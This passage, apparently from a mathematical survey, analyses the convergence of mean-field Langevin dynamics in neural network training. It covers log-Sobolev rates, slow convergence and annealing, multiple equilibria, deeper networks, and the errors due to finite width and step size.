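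In the network, $\psi$ is $\beta$ times the data term $-\mathbb E[(y-\hat y_\rho(x))\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)]$. Let $K$ bound the output of a neuron, and let $K'$ bound the average target for any given input. The network's output is an average of neurons, so $K$ bounds it too, and the data term is at most $K(K+K')$ in size. Chizat therefore obtains, for squared error,

$$\kappa\ge\beta\lambda\,e^{-2\beta K(K+K')},\qquad\text{and so a rate of}\quad\frac{2\kappa}\beta\ge2\lambda\,e^{-2\beta K(K+K')}.$$

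For the logistic loss, the exponent is $-2\beta K$. Nitanda and colleagues use a looser form of the criterion, which doubles the exponent. With $K=K'=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the guaranteed rate for squared error is 0.0037, compared with 0.2 for weight decay alone. The squared-error rate falls exponentially as $\beta$ grows.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst network of the given kind, at every moment of training. The differential inequality for the free energy only needs the constant of the current $\pi_{\rho_t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the data term is at most $K\sqrt{R(\rho_t)}$ in size, so at time $t$ the gap shrinks at a rate of at least

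$$2\lambda\,e^{-2\beta K\sqrt{R(\rho_t)}} .$$

In the same example, this rate is 0.16 once the risk has fallen to 0.01. When a network fits its data well, the data term is nearly flat, so the neurons relax almost as fast as they would under weight decay alone.

### The rate in the linear network

Here we can compare the theorem with the exact solution. The neurons are unbounded, but every frozen landscape is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, so the Bakry–Émery criterion gives $\kappa=\beta\lambda$. The theorem then guarantees that the free-energy gap decays at rate $2\lambda$.

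For a target with slope $a$, the mean $m$ and the variance $s$ of the neurons satisfy

$$\dot m=a-(1+\lambda)m,\qquad \dot s=\frac2\beta-2\lambda s .$$

The mean relaxes at the rate $1+\lambda$ and the variance at the rate $2\lambda$. Let $m_*=a/(1+\lambda)$ and $s_*=1/(\beta\lambda)$ be their equilibrium values. If the initial distribution is normal, it stays normal, and

$$F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)=\frac{1+\lambda}2(m-m_*)^2+\frac1{2\beta}\Bigl(\frac s{s_*}-1-\log\frac s{s_*}\Bigr).$$

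For $a=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and a start at mean 0 and variance 4, the two terms develop as follows.

| Time $t$ | Gap due to the mean | Gap due to the variance | Total gap | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4545 | 0.0807 | 0.5352 | 0.5352 |
| 1 | 0.0504 | 0.0608 | 0.1112 | 0.4382 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.1969 |
| 20 | under $10^{-19}$ | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.0098 |

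The term due to the mean decays at the rate $2(1+\lambda)=2.2$. The term due to the variance decays at a rate close to $2\lambda=0.2$ while $s$ is much larger than $s_*$, and at $4\lambda$ near equilibrium, where the term is quadratic in the deviation from equilibrium. The guaranteed rate of $2\lambda$ is nearly attained when the initial distribution is very wide; otherwise the actual decay is faster. The guarantee would be exact for a particle in a fixed parabolic potential, where the mean relaxes only at the rate $\lambda$. The interaction between the neurons raises that rate to $1+\lambda$, but dropping $Q$ in the proof loses this improvement.

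The network's predictions depend only on $m$ and have almost stopped changing by $t=5$, when the variance of the neurons is still more than twice its equilibrium value. A flat loss curve is therefore not evidence that the neurons have reached the Gibbs measure. With $\lambda=0.001$ and a step size of 0.01, the variance's deviation from equilibrium takes about 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, compared with about 100 for the mean.

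### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The theorem bounds the gap $F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)$, but in a real network nobody knows $F(\rho_*)$. For training on a fixed set of $n$ examples, Nitanda and colleagues show how to bound the gap from the current neurons alone. Replace the loss on each example by its tangent at the current prediction. The tangents lie below the loss, so the smallest free energy of the simplified problem is a lower bound on $F(\rho_*)$. The simplified problem has a fixed landscape, and its minimiser is $\pi_\rho$. With $g_i=\hat y_\rho(x_i)-y_i$, the lower bound for squared error is

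$$J(\rho)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(\tfrac12g_i^2+g_iy_i\Bigr)-\frac1\beta\log Z(\rho).$$

In the language of convex optimisation, $J$ is the value of a dual problem with one variable per training example, and $F(\rho)-J(\rho)$ is the duality gap. Nitanda and colleagues prove that

$$F(\rho)-J(\rho)=\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi_\rho),$$

which is exactly the upper entropy bound. The duality gap need not shrink at every moment, since $\pi_{\rho_t}$ moves along with $\rho_t$. What they prove is that the smallest value it has reached by time $t$ decays exponentially, at the same rate $2\kappa/\beta$.

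One could also stop training and draw new neurons from $\pi_\rho$. Nitanda and colleagues also bound the free-energy gap of that network, but with a larger constant. For squared error and neurons bounded by one, the factor in front of $\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi_\rho)$ is $\frac1\beta+2$, compared with $\frac1\beta$ for the trained network, so the guarantee is far weaker at low noise.

They tested the duality gap on a regression problem with $n=1000$ examples and $d=5$ inputs. A two-layer sigmoid network with orthogonal neurons generated the targets, and a network of 1000 tanh neurons learned them by noisy gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. In the notation used here, $\beta=100$ and $\lambda=0.02$. Near the end of training, the free energies of $\rho$ and $\pi_\rho$ approached the lower bound $J(\rho)$.

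The comparison relies on estimates. A thousand points have no density and hence no finite entropy, so Nitanda and colleagues estimated the entropy from the distances between neighbouring neurons. They also approximated $\log Z$ numerically and sampled $\pi_\rho$ with a separate Langevin algorithm. These methods are feasible with a few parameters per neuron but become much harder in high dimensions. Within these limits, the experiment supports convergence far more strongly than the theorem does. For tanh neurons with fixed output weights, the rate guaranteed by the uniform bound on $\kappa$ at these settings is at most $0.04\,e^{-200}$, which is less than $10^{-88}$.

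## When convergence is slow or the limit is not unique

The exponential rate from the last section can be extremely small. If the data part of the neuron potential $\Psi$ is at most $B$ in absolute value, the log-Sobolev criteria guarantee that the free-energy gap shrinks at a rate of at least $2\lambda e^{-2\beta B}$. The gap therefore falls by a factor of $e$ in a time of at most $e^{2\beta B}/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $B=1$, this bound is about 37 at $\beta=1$, 110,000 at $\beta=5$ and 2.4 billion at $\beta=10$.

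Low risk may require a much larger $\beta$ than that. The excess-risk bound requires $\beta$ of order $D$, the number of parameters of one neuron, which came to $\beta\approx34{,}000$ in the earlier example with $D=100$. The guaranteed time is then exponential in $D$, and with $B=1$ it contains the factor $e^{68{,}000}$. Training may really be that slow, or the proof may only be crude, and there are examples of both.

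### Networks that really are slow

Let each neuron have one parameter and output $h(\theta)x$, with $\mathbb E[x^2]=1$ and the target $y=2x$. The function $h$ is smooth and lies between 0 and 1. It has a peak of height $\tfrac12$ at $\theta=-1$ and a peak of height 1 at $\theta=1$, and it is zero at $\theta=0$ and far from the origin. If $m$ is the average of $h$ over the neurons, then

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-(2-m)\,h(\theta)+\tfrac\lambda2\theta^2 .$$

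$G$ is convex in $\rho$, so there is a single equilibrium. At large $\beta$, nearly all the neurons in this equilibrium are near $\theta=1$ and the risk is close to 1. If all the neurons start near $\theta=-1$ instead, the average $m$ is about $\tfrac12$ and the risk is about 2.25. For $\lambda=0.1$ the potential is $-0.70$ at $\theta=-1$ and 0 at $\theta=0$, so a neuron must climb 0.70 to leave. The time this takes grows roughly like $e^{0.7\beta}$, which is about 1,100 at $\beta=10$ and $10^{12}$ at $\beta=40$. Convexity in $\rho$ doesn't shorten the wait, because neurons move continuously in $\theta$ and have to cross the barrier.

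Convergence can be slow in high dimensions for similar reasons. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, consider targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. The computing time in their guarantee is exponential in an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the input dimension when the data vary mainly along a few directions. They think exponential time may be unavoidable in the worst case.

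They also find conditions for polynomial time when the neurons' weights are constrained to a sphere, whereas similar conditions in ordinary space still lead to exponential time. The difference comes from the sphere's curvature, which raises the Bakry–Émery lower bound on the log-Sobolev constant. For the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^D$, curvature contributes $D-2$, so if the second derivatives of $\Psi$ are nowhere below $-K$, the constant is at least $D-2-\beta K$. If $K$ is small enough, $\beta$ can then grow in proportion to $D$ without any exponential factor. Flat space has no curvature term, and weight decay can make up for its absence only if $\lambda>K$.

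### Guarantees that are merely weak

The uniform bound allows for the worst landscape that training could produce, but near equilibrium only the landscape at equilibrium matters. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, measure the distance to equilibrium by the $\chi^2$-divergence, $\int(\rho/\rho_*-1)^2\rho_*\,d\theta$. Once this is small enough, it decays at a rate of at least $2c/\beta$. Here $c$ is the Poincaré constant of $\rho_*$, the largest number for which $c\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\le\int\|\nabla f\|^2\rho_*\,d\theta$ for every function $f$. It is at least as large as the log-Sobolev constant of $\rho_*$.

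Suppose that at equilibrium the network fits its data well enough for the data part of $\Psi$ to be at most 0.1 in size. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the perturbation criterion of the last section gives $c\ge e^{-2}$, so the local time constant is at most 37. The uniform bound for the same network, with $B=1$, was 2.4 billion. The local result does not bound how long the neurons take to get near equilibrium, and the stuck network above shows that this can be the slow part.

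*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (Wang, Mousavi-Hosseini and Chizat, 2024) shows that the local rate for learning a single neuron can depend only polynomially on $\beta$ and the dimension, whereas all earlier analyses gave exponential dependence. The paper changes the algorithm so that only the neurons' input weights follow the Langevin dynamics, while the output weights are always optimal for the current input weights. Each step takes more computation, but the change removes the difficulty that trainable output weights caused for the log-Sobolev inequality.

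The relaxation time also depends on the shape of the set of minima. In the double well, the minima are separate points with a barrier between them, but the minima of very large networks often appear to form connected sets. Gong (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, studies one particle in a fixed landscape whose minima form a smooth, closed, connected surface. Near the surface, the landscape satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that the squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of the height above the minimum. The landscape may have local maxima elsewhere. For large $\beta$, the Poincaré constant then has a lower bound that doesn't depend on $\beta$, and the relaxation time grows about linearly in $\beta$, because the particle can diffuse along the surface without climbing.

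### Lowering the noise during training

A natural remedy is to start with strong noise, which carries neurons over barriers, and to reduce it gradually. This is called annealing. Chizat proved that it works for the mean-field Langevin dynamics if the noise falls slowly enough. Suppose the log-Sobolev constant at inverse temperature $\beta$ is at least $C_0e^{-\alpha_*\beta}$, which holds for the bounded networks above with $\alpha_*=2B$. Let the temperature at a late time $t$ be

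$$\frac1{\beta_t}=\frac{\alpha}{\log t},\qquad \alpha>\alpha_* .$$

Then, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$F_t(\rho_t)-\min F_t\le C\,t^{-(1-\alpha_*/\alpha-\varepsilon)},\qquad G(\rho_t)-\inf G\le C'\,\frac{\log\log t}{\log t},$$

where $F_t$ is the free energy at the current temperature. The first bound says that the neurons keep up with the moving equilibrium. At time $t$ the relaxation time is about $e^{\alpha_*\beta_t}=t^{\alpha_*/\alpha}$, which is less than the time already elapsed. The second bound is much weaker because the equilibrium itself approaches the minimum of the regularised risk only as fast as the temperature falls. Going from $t=10^9$ to $t=10^{18}$ reduces the factor $\log\log t/\log t$ from 0.146 to 0.090.

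So annealing still takes time exponential in $\beta$. With $B=1$ and $\alpha=2.2$, the schedule reaches $\beta=10$ at $t=e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion, and doubling $\beta$ requires squaring the time. But annealing converges to the minimum of $G$ itself, which is impossible at any fixed temperature.

Chizat notes that in a fixed landscape a faster schedule can fail. A particle that must climb a height $h$ to leave a poor well escapes at time $t$ at a rate of about $e^{-\beta_t h}=t^{-h/\alpha}$. If $\alpha<h$, the integral of this rate over all future time is finite, so the particle has a positive probability of never leaving.

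A faster schedule is possible if the goal is only a fixed relative accuracy, such as a value within 1% of the minimum. For this goal, Wang and colleagues reduce the running time of their modified algorithm from $e^{O(\lambda^{-2})}$ to $e^{O(\lambda^{-1}\log\lambda^{-1})}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on the output weights. For $\lambda=0.01$, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 10,000 to about 460.

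Much faster cooling schedules may work well in practice. Chizat used 50 particles to reproduce a distribution of 10 points on a two-dimensional torus. This is a convex problem of the same type, but not a neural network. The temperature fell like $20/(t+1)$ with iteration $t$, and Chizat switched off the noise after 800 iterations. Over ten runs, the annealed particles consistently reached lower objective values than noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

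### Several equilibria

Everything so far assumes that $G$ is convex in $\rho$. Without convexity, the self-consistent equation can have several solutions, and the initial distribution determines which one the dynamics approach.

Monmarché and Reygner (2024), in *Local convergence rates for Wasserstein gradient flows and McKean-Vlasov equations*, analyse particles on a line that sit in the double well $x^4/4-x^2/2$ and attract each other with the pair energy $a(x-y)^2$. For $a=\tfrac12$ the quadratic terms cancel. If $m$ is the mean position, the potential of one particle is $x^4/4-mx$ up to a constant, and a stationary distribution has the form

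$$\rho_*(x)\propto e^{-\beta(x^4/4-mx)},\qquad\text{with mean } m .$$

By symmetry, $m=0$ is always a solution. Putting a small $m$ into the exponent gives a distribution whose mean is about $\beta m$ times the variance at $m=0$. That variance is $0.676/\sqrt\beta$, so the mean is about $0.676\sqrt\beta\,m$. The factor multiplying $m$ exceeds one when $\beta>2.19$. Beyond that point, the noise is too weak to keep the particles spread over both sides, and their attraction can gather them on one side. Two more solutions then exist, and their means approach $1$ and $-1$ as $\beta$ grows.

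For $\beta$ below the critical value, all initial distributions converge exponentially to the unique equilibrium. At the critical value, Monmarché and Reygner prove only that the distance to equilibrium is at most of order $t^{-1/3}$. Above the critical value, there are three equilibria. The symmetric one is unstable, and each of the other two attracts every initial distribution within some Wasserstein distance of it, exponentially fast.

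The log-Sobolev inequality still holds here, with the same constant for every proximal Gibbs distribution, but the upper entropy bound $F(\rho)-\min F\le\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi_\rho)$ fails. Every stationary distribution equals its own proximal Gibbs distribution, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is positive unless the distribution is a global minimiser.

The particles in this double well have at most three stationary distributions. *Continuity and Discontinuity of McKean-Vlasov Phase Transitions via Bifurcation Theory* (2026) describes a four-well potential in the plane that allows up to nine stationary distributions. As the temperature falls, the symmetry breaks first in the direction with the deeper wells and later in the other direction. In other examples, a new equilibrium appears suddenly, far from the existing ones.

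*Well-posedness and stationary solutions of McKean-Vlasov (S)PDEs* (2022) points out that a finite system can have a unique stationary law even when its limiting equation has several. The counting argument for the joint Gibbs measure gives a histogram $\rho$ of $N$ particles a probability of about $e^{-\beta NF(\rho)}$, up to normalisation. If moving from one equilibrium to another requires passing through histograms whose free energy is higher by $\Delta$, the wait for such a move should grow roughly like $e^{\beta N\Delta}$. A wide system therefore stays near one equilibrium for any realistic time, and the unique stationary law describes averages over times too long to observe.

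### Convergence without convexity

One way to recover a unique limit is to keep the interaction weak. Suppose that every frozen landscape $\Psi(\cdot;\rho)$ has curvature of at least $\Lambda$ in every direction, and that the force on a neuron changes by at most $M$ times the Wasserstein distance when the distribution of the others changes. *Exponential Ergodicity of Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics by Synchronous Coupling* (2026) proves that if $\Lambda>M$, any two solutions satisfy

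$$W_2(\rho_t,\rho_t')\le e^{-(\Lambda-M)t}\,W_2(\rho_0,\rho_0').$$

The proof runs two copies of the process with the same Brownian motion, so the noise cancels from their difference and only the drift remains. Curvature pulls the copies together at rate $\Lambda$, and the interaction can push them apart at rate at most $M$. Because the noise cancels, the convergence rate does not deteriorate at low temperature. Under nearly the same condition, repeatedly replacing $\rho$ by its proximal Gibbs distribution also converges, and each step shrinks the error by the factor $M/\Lambda$. The landscape for each fixed $\rho$ must have only one valley. For a network, this requires weight decay strong enough to outweigh everything the data contribute.

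Monmarché and Reygner also treat weak interactions but allow several valleys. If the proximal Gibbs distributions share a log-Sobolev constant $\kappa$ and $M$ is as above, their derivation gives exponential convergence when $\beta M<\kappa$. (The condition printed in the paper is four times weaker, which must be a slip. The attracting particles of the last section, with attraction $c$ and confinement $\lambda$, would satisfy it for $\lambda<c<4\lambda$, and their mean runs off to infinity.)

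Noise can also compensate for a mild lack of convexity. Wang and Chizat show that their local result still holds if $G(\rho)-\tau_0\mathrm{Ent}(\rho)$ is convex for some $\tau_0$ below the temperature $1/\beta$. The guaranteed rate then drops from $2c/\beta$ to $2(1/\beta-\tau_0)c$. When neither the interaction nor the lack of convexity is small, most available results are local. For example, *Long-time behavior of McKean–Vlasov stochastic systems with singular coefficients* (2026) proves attraction to individual equilibria where several coexist.

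### Why extra layers break the argument

The risk of a two-layer network is convex in $\rho$ because the output is an average over neurons and hence linear in $\rho$. A second hidden layer breaks this linearity because it applies its own weights to the output of the first. The simplest example multiplies the input by the mean $m_1$ of the first layer's parameters and then by the mean $m_2$ of the second layer's. For the target $y=x$ with $\mathbb E[x^2]=1$, half the risk is $\tfrac12(1-m_1m_2)^2$, which is zero at $m_1=m_2=1$ and at $m_1=m_2=-1$. Mixing these two networks equally, layer by layer, makes both means zero and raises half the risk to $\tfrac12$. In a two-layer network with neurons $uwx$, the same mixture keeps the risk at zero because each neuron's $u$ and $w$ stay together.

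A network with more than one hidden layer is harder even to describe by a distribution, because a weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, one in each layer, and we can relabel each layer separately. *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) solves this by giving each layer a fixed probability space of labels. It treats the weights as functions of these labels, and the functions change during training. For bounded, smooth activations, SGD on a network with two hidden layers stays close to the resulting limit over any fixed time if the narrower layer is wide enough.

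They also prove that, without noise or weight decay, the limit reaches the lowest possible risk for a convex loss such as squared error. The proof relies on the first layer's ability to approximate any function, rather than on convexity in $\rho$. If the initial first-layer weights cover the whole space, a topological argument shows that they still do so at every finite time. The middle weights stop moving only if the error signal they receive is uncorrelated with every first-layer neuron. Since these neurons together can approximate any function, the error signal must vanish. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the weights converge and that the middle weights slow down uniformly.

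*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021) shows that in common architectures with four or more layers and the usual independent random initial weights, all the weights of an intermediate layer move by the same amount, so the layer has only one degree of freedom during training. Suitably correlated initial weights avoid this problem, and for them Nguyen and Pham prove global convergence at any depth, again assuming that the weights converge.

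*Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs* (Daudin and Delarue, 2025) comes closer to a Gibbs measure than these theorems, none of which involves one. It studies residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input, in the limit of infinitely many layers and infinitely many neurons per layer. An entropy term penalises each layer's parameter distribution for departing from a fixed prior. The problem is not convex and may have several minimisers. But for an open and dense set of data distributions, meaning that a small change to the data can always remove an exception, the minimiser is unique and stable, and a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds near it. Gradient descent should therefore converge exponentially from a nearby start, although Daudin and Delarue only sketch this step. The result covers tanh neurons but not ReLU, and for standard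 neurons with trainable output weights, the penalty on large weights must grow faster than ordinary weight decay.

### Low loss without equilibrium

Someone who only wants a network with low loss may not need the Gibbs measure. In the linear network, the predictions settled long before the spread of the neurons did, and without weight decay they settled even though there was no equilibrium. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) treats the case without an equilibrium more generally. If the loss satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and some further conditions, Langevin dynamics moves towards the set of global minimisers even when $e^{-\beta L}$ has infinite total mass and the log-Sobolev argument does not apply.

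Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for deep networks of finite width in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. The network has a fixed number of hidden layers with $m$ neurons each and uses the standard parameterisation, without the factor $1/N$. It trains on $n$ examples by continuous-time Langevin dynamics with weight decay. Let $b$ be the inverse temperature that multiplies the whole network's loss $\mathcal L$, which corresponds to $\beta N$ in the joint Gibbs measure. Let $p_0$ be the Gaussian distribution that would be stationary under noise and weight decay alone. The initial weights are drawn from $p_0$, and the stationary law $p_\infty$ of the full dynamics is proportional to $e^{-b\mathcal L}p_0$.

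The proof never asks how close the current law $p_t$ is to $p_\infty$. It uses only the fact that the relative entropy $\mathcal H(p_t\,|\,p_\infty)$ cannot increase, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Since $\log(p_\infty/p_0)=-b\mathcal L-\log Z$ and $\mathcal L\ge0$,

$$\mathcal H(p_t\,|\,p_0)=\mathcal H(p_t\,|\,p_\infty)-b\,\mathbb E_{p_t}\mathcal L-\log Z\le\mathcal H(p_0\,|\,p_\infty)-\log Z=b\,\mathbb E_{p_0}\mathcal L .$$

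The law of the weights thus stays within a fixed relative entropy of the initial law for all time, and more noise makes the bound tighter. Tsipory and colleagues prove a stronger version, by which an event with a tiny enough probability at the start remains unlikely throughout training. They apply it to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is too small. As long as this eigenvalue is large, gradient descent reduces every error on the training set. The result is

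$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\theta_t)\le\bigl(\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\theta_0)-\mathcal L_\infty\bigr)e^{-c\mu mt/n}+\mathcal L_\infty ,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mu>0$ measures how distinct the training inputs are. The exponent does not contain the temperature, in contrast to every log-Sobolev rate above.

The temperature appears in the floor $\mathcal L_\infty$ instead. When the network is wide enough, the floor is of order $n/b$ for one hidden layer and $n^2/b$ for deeper networks. The width $m$ must be at least of order $bn$, up to logarithms, so to reach a given small loss it must grow like $n^2$ for one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deeper networks. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is a million neurons in a single hidden layer, or a billion in each hidden layer of a deeper network. The theorem also requires bounded targets and smooth activations that are bounded at least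 in the last hidden layer.

The low-temperature requirement is partly unavoidable. An earlier result by Harel and colleagues bounds the gap between test and training loss by roughly $\sqrt{b/n}$ for such dynamics. If $b$ grew more slowly than $n$, this gap would vanish even for random labels. No network can predict random labels on new data, so neither the test loss nor the training loss could be small.

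For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues add that the loss goes to zero with high probability if the network is wide enough, the input dimension is not too large, and the noise is switched off after a suitable time, leaving plain gradient flow. In experiments with such a network, the training loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/b$. The network's derivative with respect to its parameters also turned far from its initial direction, which suggests that training was not lazy, although the theorem does not exclude lazy training. They could not extend the proof to the mean-field scaling.

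## How wide the network and how small the steps must be

The convergence theorems for the mean-field Langevin dynamics describe an infinitely wide network trained in continuous time. A real network has $N$ neurons, takes steps of size $\eta$ and sees only a few examples per step. Theorem 5 of Mei and colleagues carries convergence over to such a network. It concerns noisy SGD with $\beta$ at least a constant times $D$. For every accuracy $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time $T$, independent of $N$, such that with high probability

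$$R_N(\theta^k)\le\inf_\rho\Bigl\{R(\rho)+\lambda\int\|\theta\|^2d\rho\Bigr\}+\varepsilon$$

throughout the period from $T$ to $10T$, provided that both $N$ and $1/\eta$ are at least $Ce^{CT}D$.

The proof combines an earlier result that the infinitely wide network comes close to equilibrium by time $T$ with the fixed-time bound, which shows that the finite network stays close to the infinite one until then. The bound contributes the factor $e^{CT}$. With $C=1$, $D=10$ and $T=5$, the theorem requires about 1,500 neurons. But Mei and colleagues expect $T=e^{O(D)}$ "quite generally", which would make the required width doubly exponential in $D$. With the same $C$ and $D$ but $T=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, the required width is about $10^{9567}$.

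The exponential comes from allowing the gap between the real and ideal neurons to grow at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose that finite width pushes the network off course at a constant rate $s$. If existing gaps grow at rate $C$, the gap after time $t$ is $s(e^{Ct}-1)/C$. If they shrink at rate $c$, it never exceeds $s/c$. With $s=0.01$ and $C=c=1$, the gap reaches 220 at $t=10$ in the first case and never exceeds 0.01 in the second. Noisy SGD relaxes towards an equilibrium, so old errors fade, which suggests that a bound uniform in time should exist. Later work found such bounds and separated the errors due to finite width, finite step size and minibatches.

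### All three errors in the linear network

For the linear network we can calculate the three errors together. Take a target with slope $a$, standard normal inputs and minibatches of $B$ examples. At equilibrium the network's slope $\bar\theta$ fluctuates around $a/(1+\lambda)$, and to leading order in the step size its variance is

$$\frac1{1+\lambda}\Bigl(\frac1{\beta N}+\frac{\eta r^2}{B}\Bigr),\qquad r=\frac{\lambda a}{1+\lambda},$$

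where $r$ is the error in the slope that weight decay leaves behind. The first term is the added noise, averaged over $N$ neurons. The second is the minibatch noise, which does not depend on the width.

For $a=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\beta=10$, $\eta=0.01$ and one example per step, the first term contributes $9.1\times10^{-5}$ at $N=1000$ and the second contributes $7.5\times10^{-5}$. The two terms are equal at about 1,200 neurons. Beyond that width, smaller steps or larger minibatches reduce the error more than extra neurons do.

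Finite steps distort the equilibrium even when the gradients are exact. In this network, they multiply the variance of a neuron around the average by $1/(1-\eta\lambda/2)$, an increase of only 0.05%.

### The error due to finite width

Consider exact gradients and vanishing steps, so that width is the only source of error. The $N$ neurons then have a joint law $\nu$ on $\mathbb R^{ND}$, and their free energy per neuron is

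$$F_N(\nu)=\mathbb E_\nu[G_N(\theta)]-\frac1{\beta N}\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The joint Gibbs measure $\mu_N$ minimises it. In 2022 Chen, Ren and Wang, in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, showed that its minimum is close to the free energy of the infinite network. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$0\le F_N(\mu_N)-F(\rho_*)\le\frac{C}{\beta\kappa N},$$

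where $\kappa$ is the log-Sobolev constant of the proximal Gibbs distributions. They also bounded the dependence between neurons during training. As Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games*, summarise that result, the relative entropy between the law of $k$ neurons and $k$ independent draws from $\rho_t$ is of order $e^{-at}+k/N$ for some $a>0$.

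Because $\kappa$ is in the denominator, the bound requires exponentially more neurons as the noise falls. For neurons and targets bounded by 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the guaranteed $\kappa$ makes $1/(\beta\kappa)$ about 550 at $\beta=1$ and $2\times10^{16}$ at $\beta=10$.

Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, removed this factor. The idea is that a single particle suffices to simulate Langevin dynamics in a fixed landscape, so a width error can only come from the nonlinearity of the loss. For squared error a short calculation shows it. Expand $G_N$ around $\rho_*$, as in the proof of the lower entropy bound, and replace $\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)$ by $-\frac1\beta\log\rho_*$ plus a constant. The result is exact for every joint law $\nu$:

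$$F_N(\nu)-F(\rho_*)=\frac1{\beta N}\mathcal H(\nu\,|\,\rho_*^{\otimes N})+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\nu\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[(\hat y(x;\theta)-\hat y_{\rho_*}(x))^2\bigr].$$

Here $\rho_*^{\otimes N}$ is the law of $N$ independent neurons drawn from $\rho_*$. For $\nu=\rho_*^{\otimes N}$ the relative entropy is zero, and the last term is the variance of an average of $N$ independent outputs, divided by two. If $K$ bounds the output of a neuron, that is at most $K^2/2N$. Since $\mu_N$ has the lowest free energy of all joint laws,

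$$F_N(\mu_N)-F(\rho_*)\le\frac{K^2}{2N}.$$

For other smooth convex losses, Nitanda's bound has an extra factor for the curvature of the loss. It also has a bound on the mean squared output of a neuron under $\rho_*$ in place of $K^2$, and it contains neither $\beta$ nor $\kappa$.

Both terms of the exact formula are nonnegative, so the bound applies to each. The mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is at most $K^2/N$. The relative entropy $\mathcal H(\mu_N\,|\,\rho_*^{\otimes N})$ is at most $\beta K^2/2$ for the entire network, however many neurons it has. In the linear network with $\lambda=0.1$, this relative entropy is 0.74 at every width, because the loss constrains only one direction in parameter space.

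### How fast a finite network reaches equilibrium

Nitanda's bound compares two equilibria. To use it during training, we also need the speed at which $N$ neurons approach $\mu_N$. Together they are one particle in a fixed landscape, so the standard argument applies. If $\mu_N$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\kappa_N$, then

$$F_N(\nu_t)-F(\rho_*)\le e^{-2\kappa_Nt/\beta}\bigl(F_N(\nu_0)-F_N(\mu_N)\bigr)+\frac{K^2}{2N}.$$

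The width error now stays constant in time, but the bound is useful for wide networks only if $\kappa_N$ doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, and the Holley–Stroock criterion can't guarantee this. The exponent of $\mu_N$ contains the data term $\beta N\cdot\frac12R_N$, which can vary by $2\beta N$ when outputs and targets are bounded by 1. The criterion's lower bound on $\kappa_N$ therefore includes a factor of $e^{-2\beta N}$, which is $e^{-200}$ for $\beta=1$ and 100 neurons.

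The criterion is far too pessimistic, at least in simple cases. In the linear network, $\kappa_N=\beta\lambda$ for every $N\ge2$. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* (Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound on $\kappa_N$ that is independent of $N$ for a broad class of two-layer networks. The proof constructs a map that carries a standard normal distribution on $\mathbb R^{ND}$ to $\mu_N$ and stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$. The normal distribution has log-Sobolev constant 1 in any dimension, and such a map divides the constant by at most $L^2$, so $\kappa_N\ge1/L^2$.

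The map comes from running a diffusion that gradually turns $\mu_N$ into a normal distribution, and then reversing the flow. How much the map stretches distances depends on the covariances of certain tilted versions of $\mu_N$. If the neurons were independent, these covariances would not grow with $N$. Chewi and colleagues adapt Nitanda's argument to show that the neurons are close enough to independent for this to hold, even though the tilting treats each neuron differently. Kook and colleagues had earlier used the same map with the propagation-of-chaos bound of Chen, Ren and Wang. That bound already contained an exponentially large factor, and constructing the map exponentiated it again.

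Let $S$ bound the slope of a neuron's output in its parameters and $M$ the slope of the loss in the network's output. For a loss with curvature at most one, the new bound is, up to a constant factor in front,

$$\frac1{\kappa_N}\lesssim\frac1{\beta\lambda}\exp\Bigl[O\Bigl(\frac{S^2}\lambda+\frac{\beta S^2M^2}\lambda+\frac{\beta^2S^6M^4}{\lambda^3}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

It contains neither $N$ nor $D$, and it even covers ReLU neurons with fixed output weights if the loss has a bounded slope, as the logistic loss does. But it is still too weak to be useful in practice. For $S=M=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the last term in the exponent is 100,000, ignoring constants.

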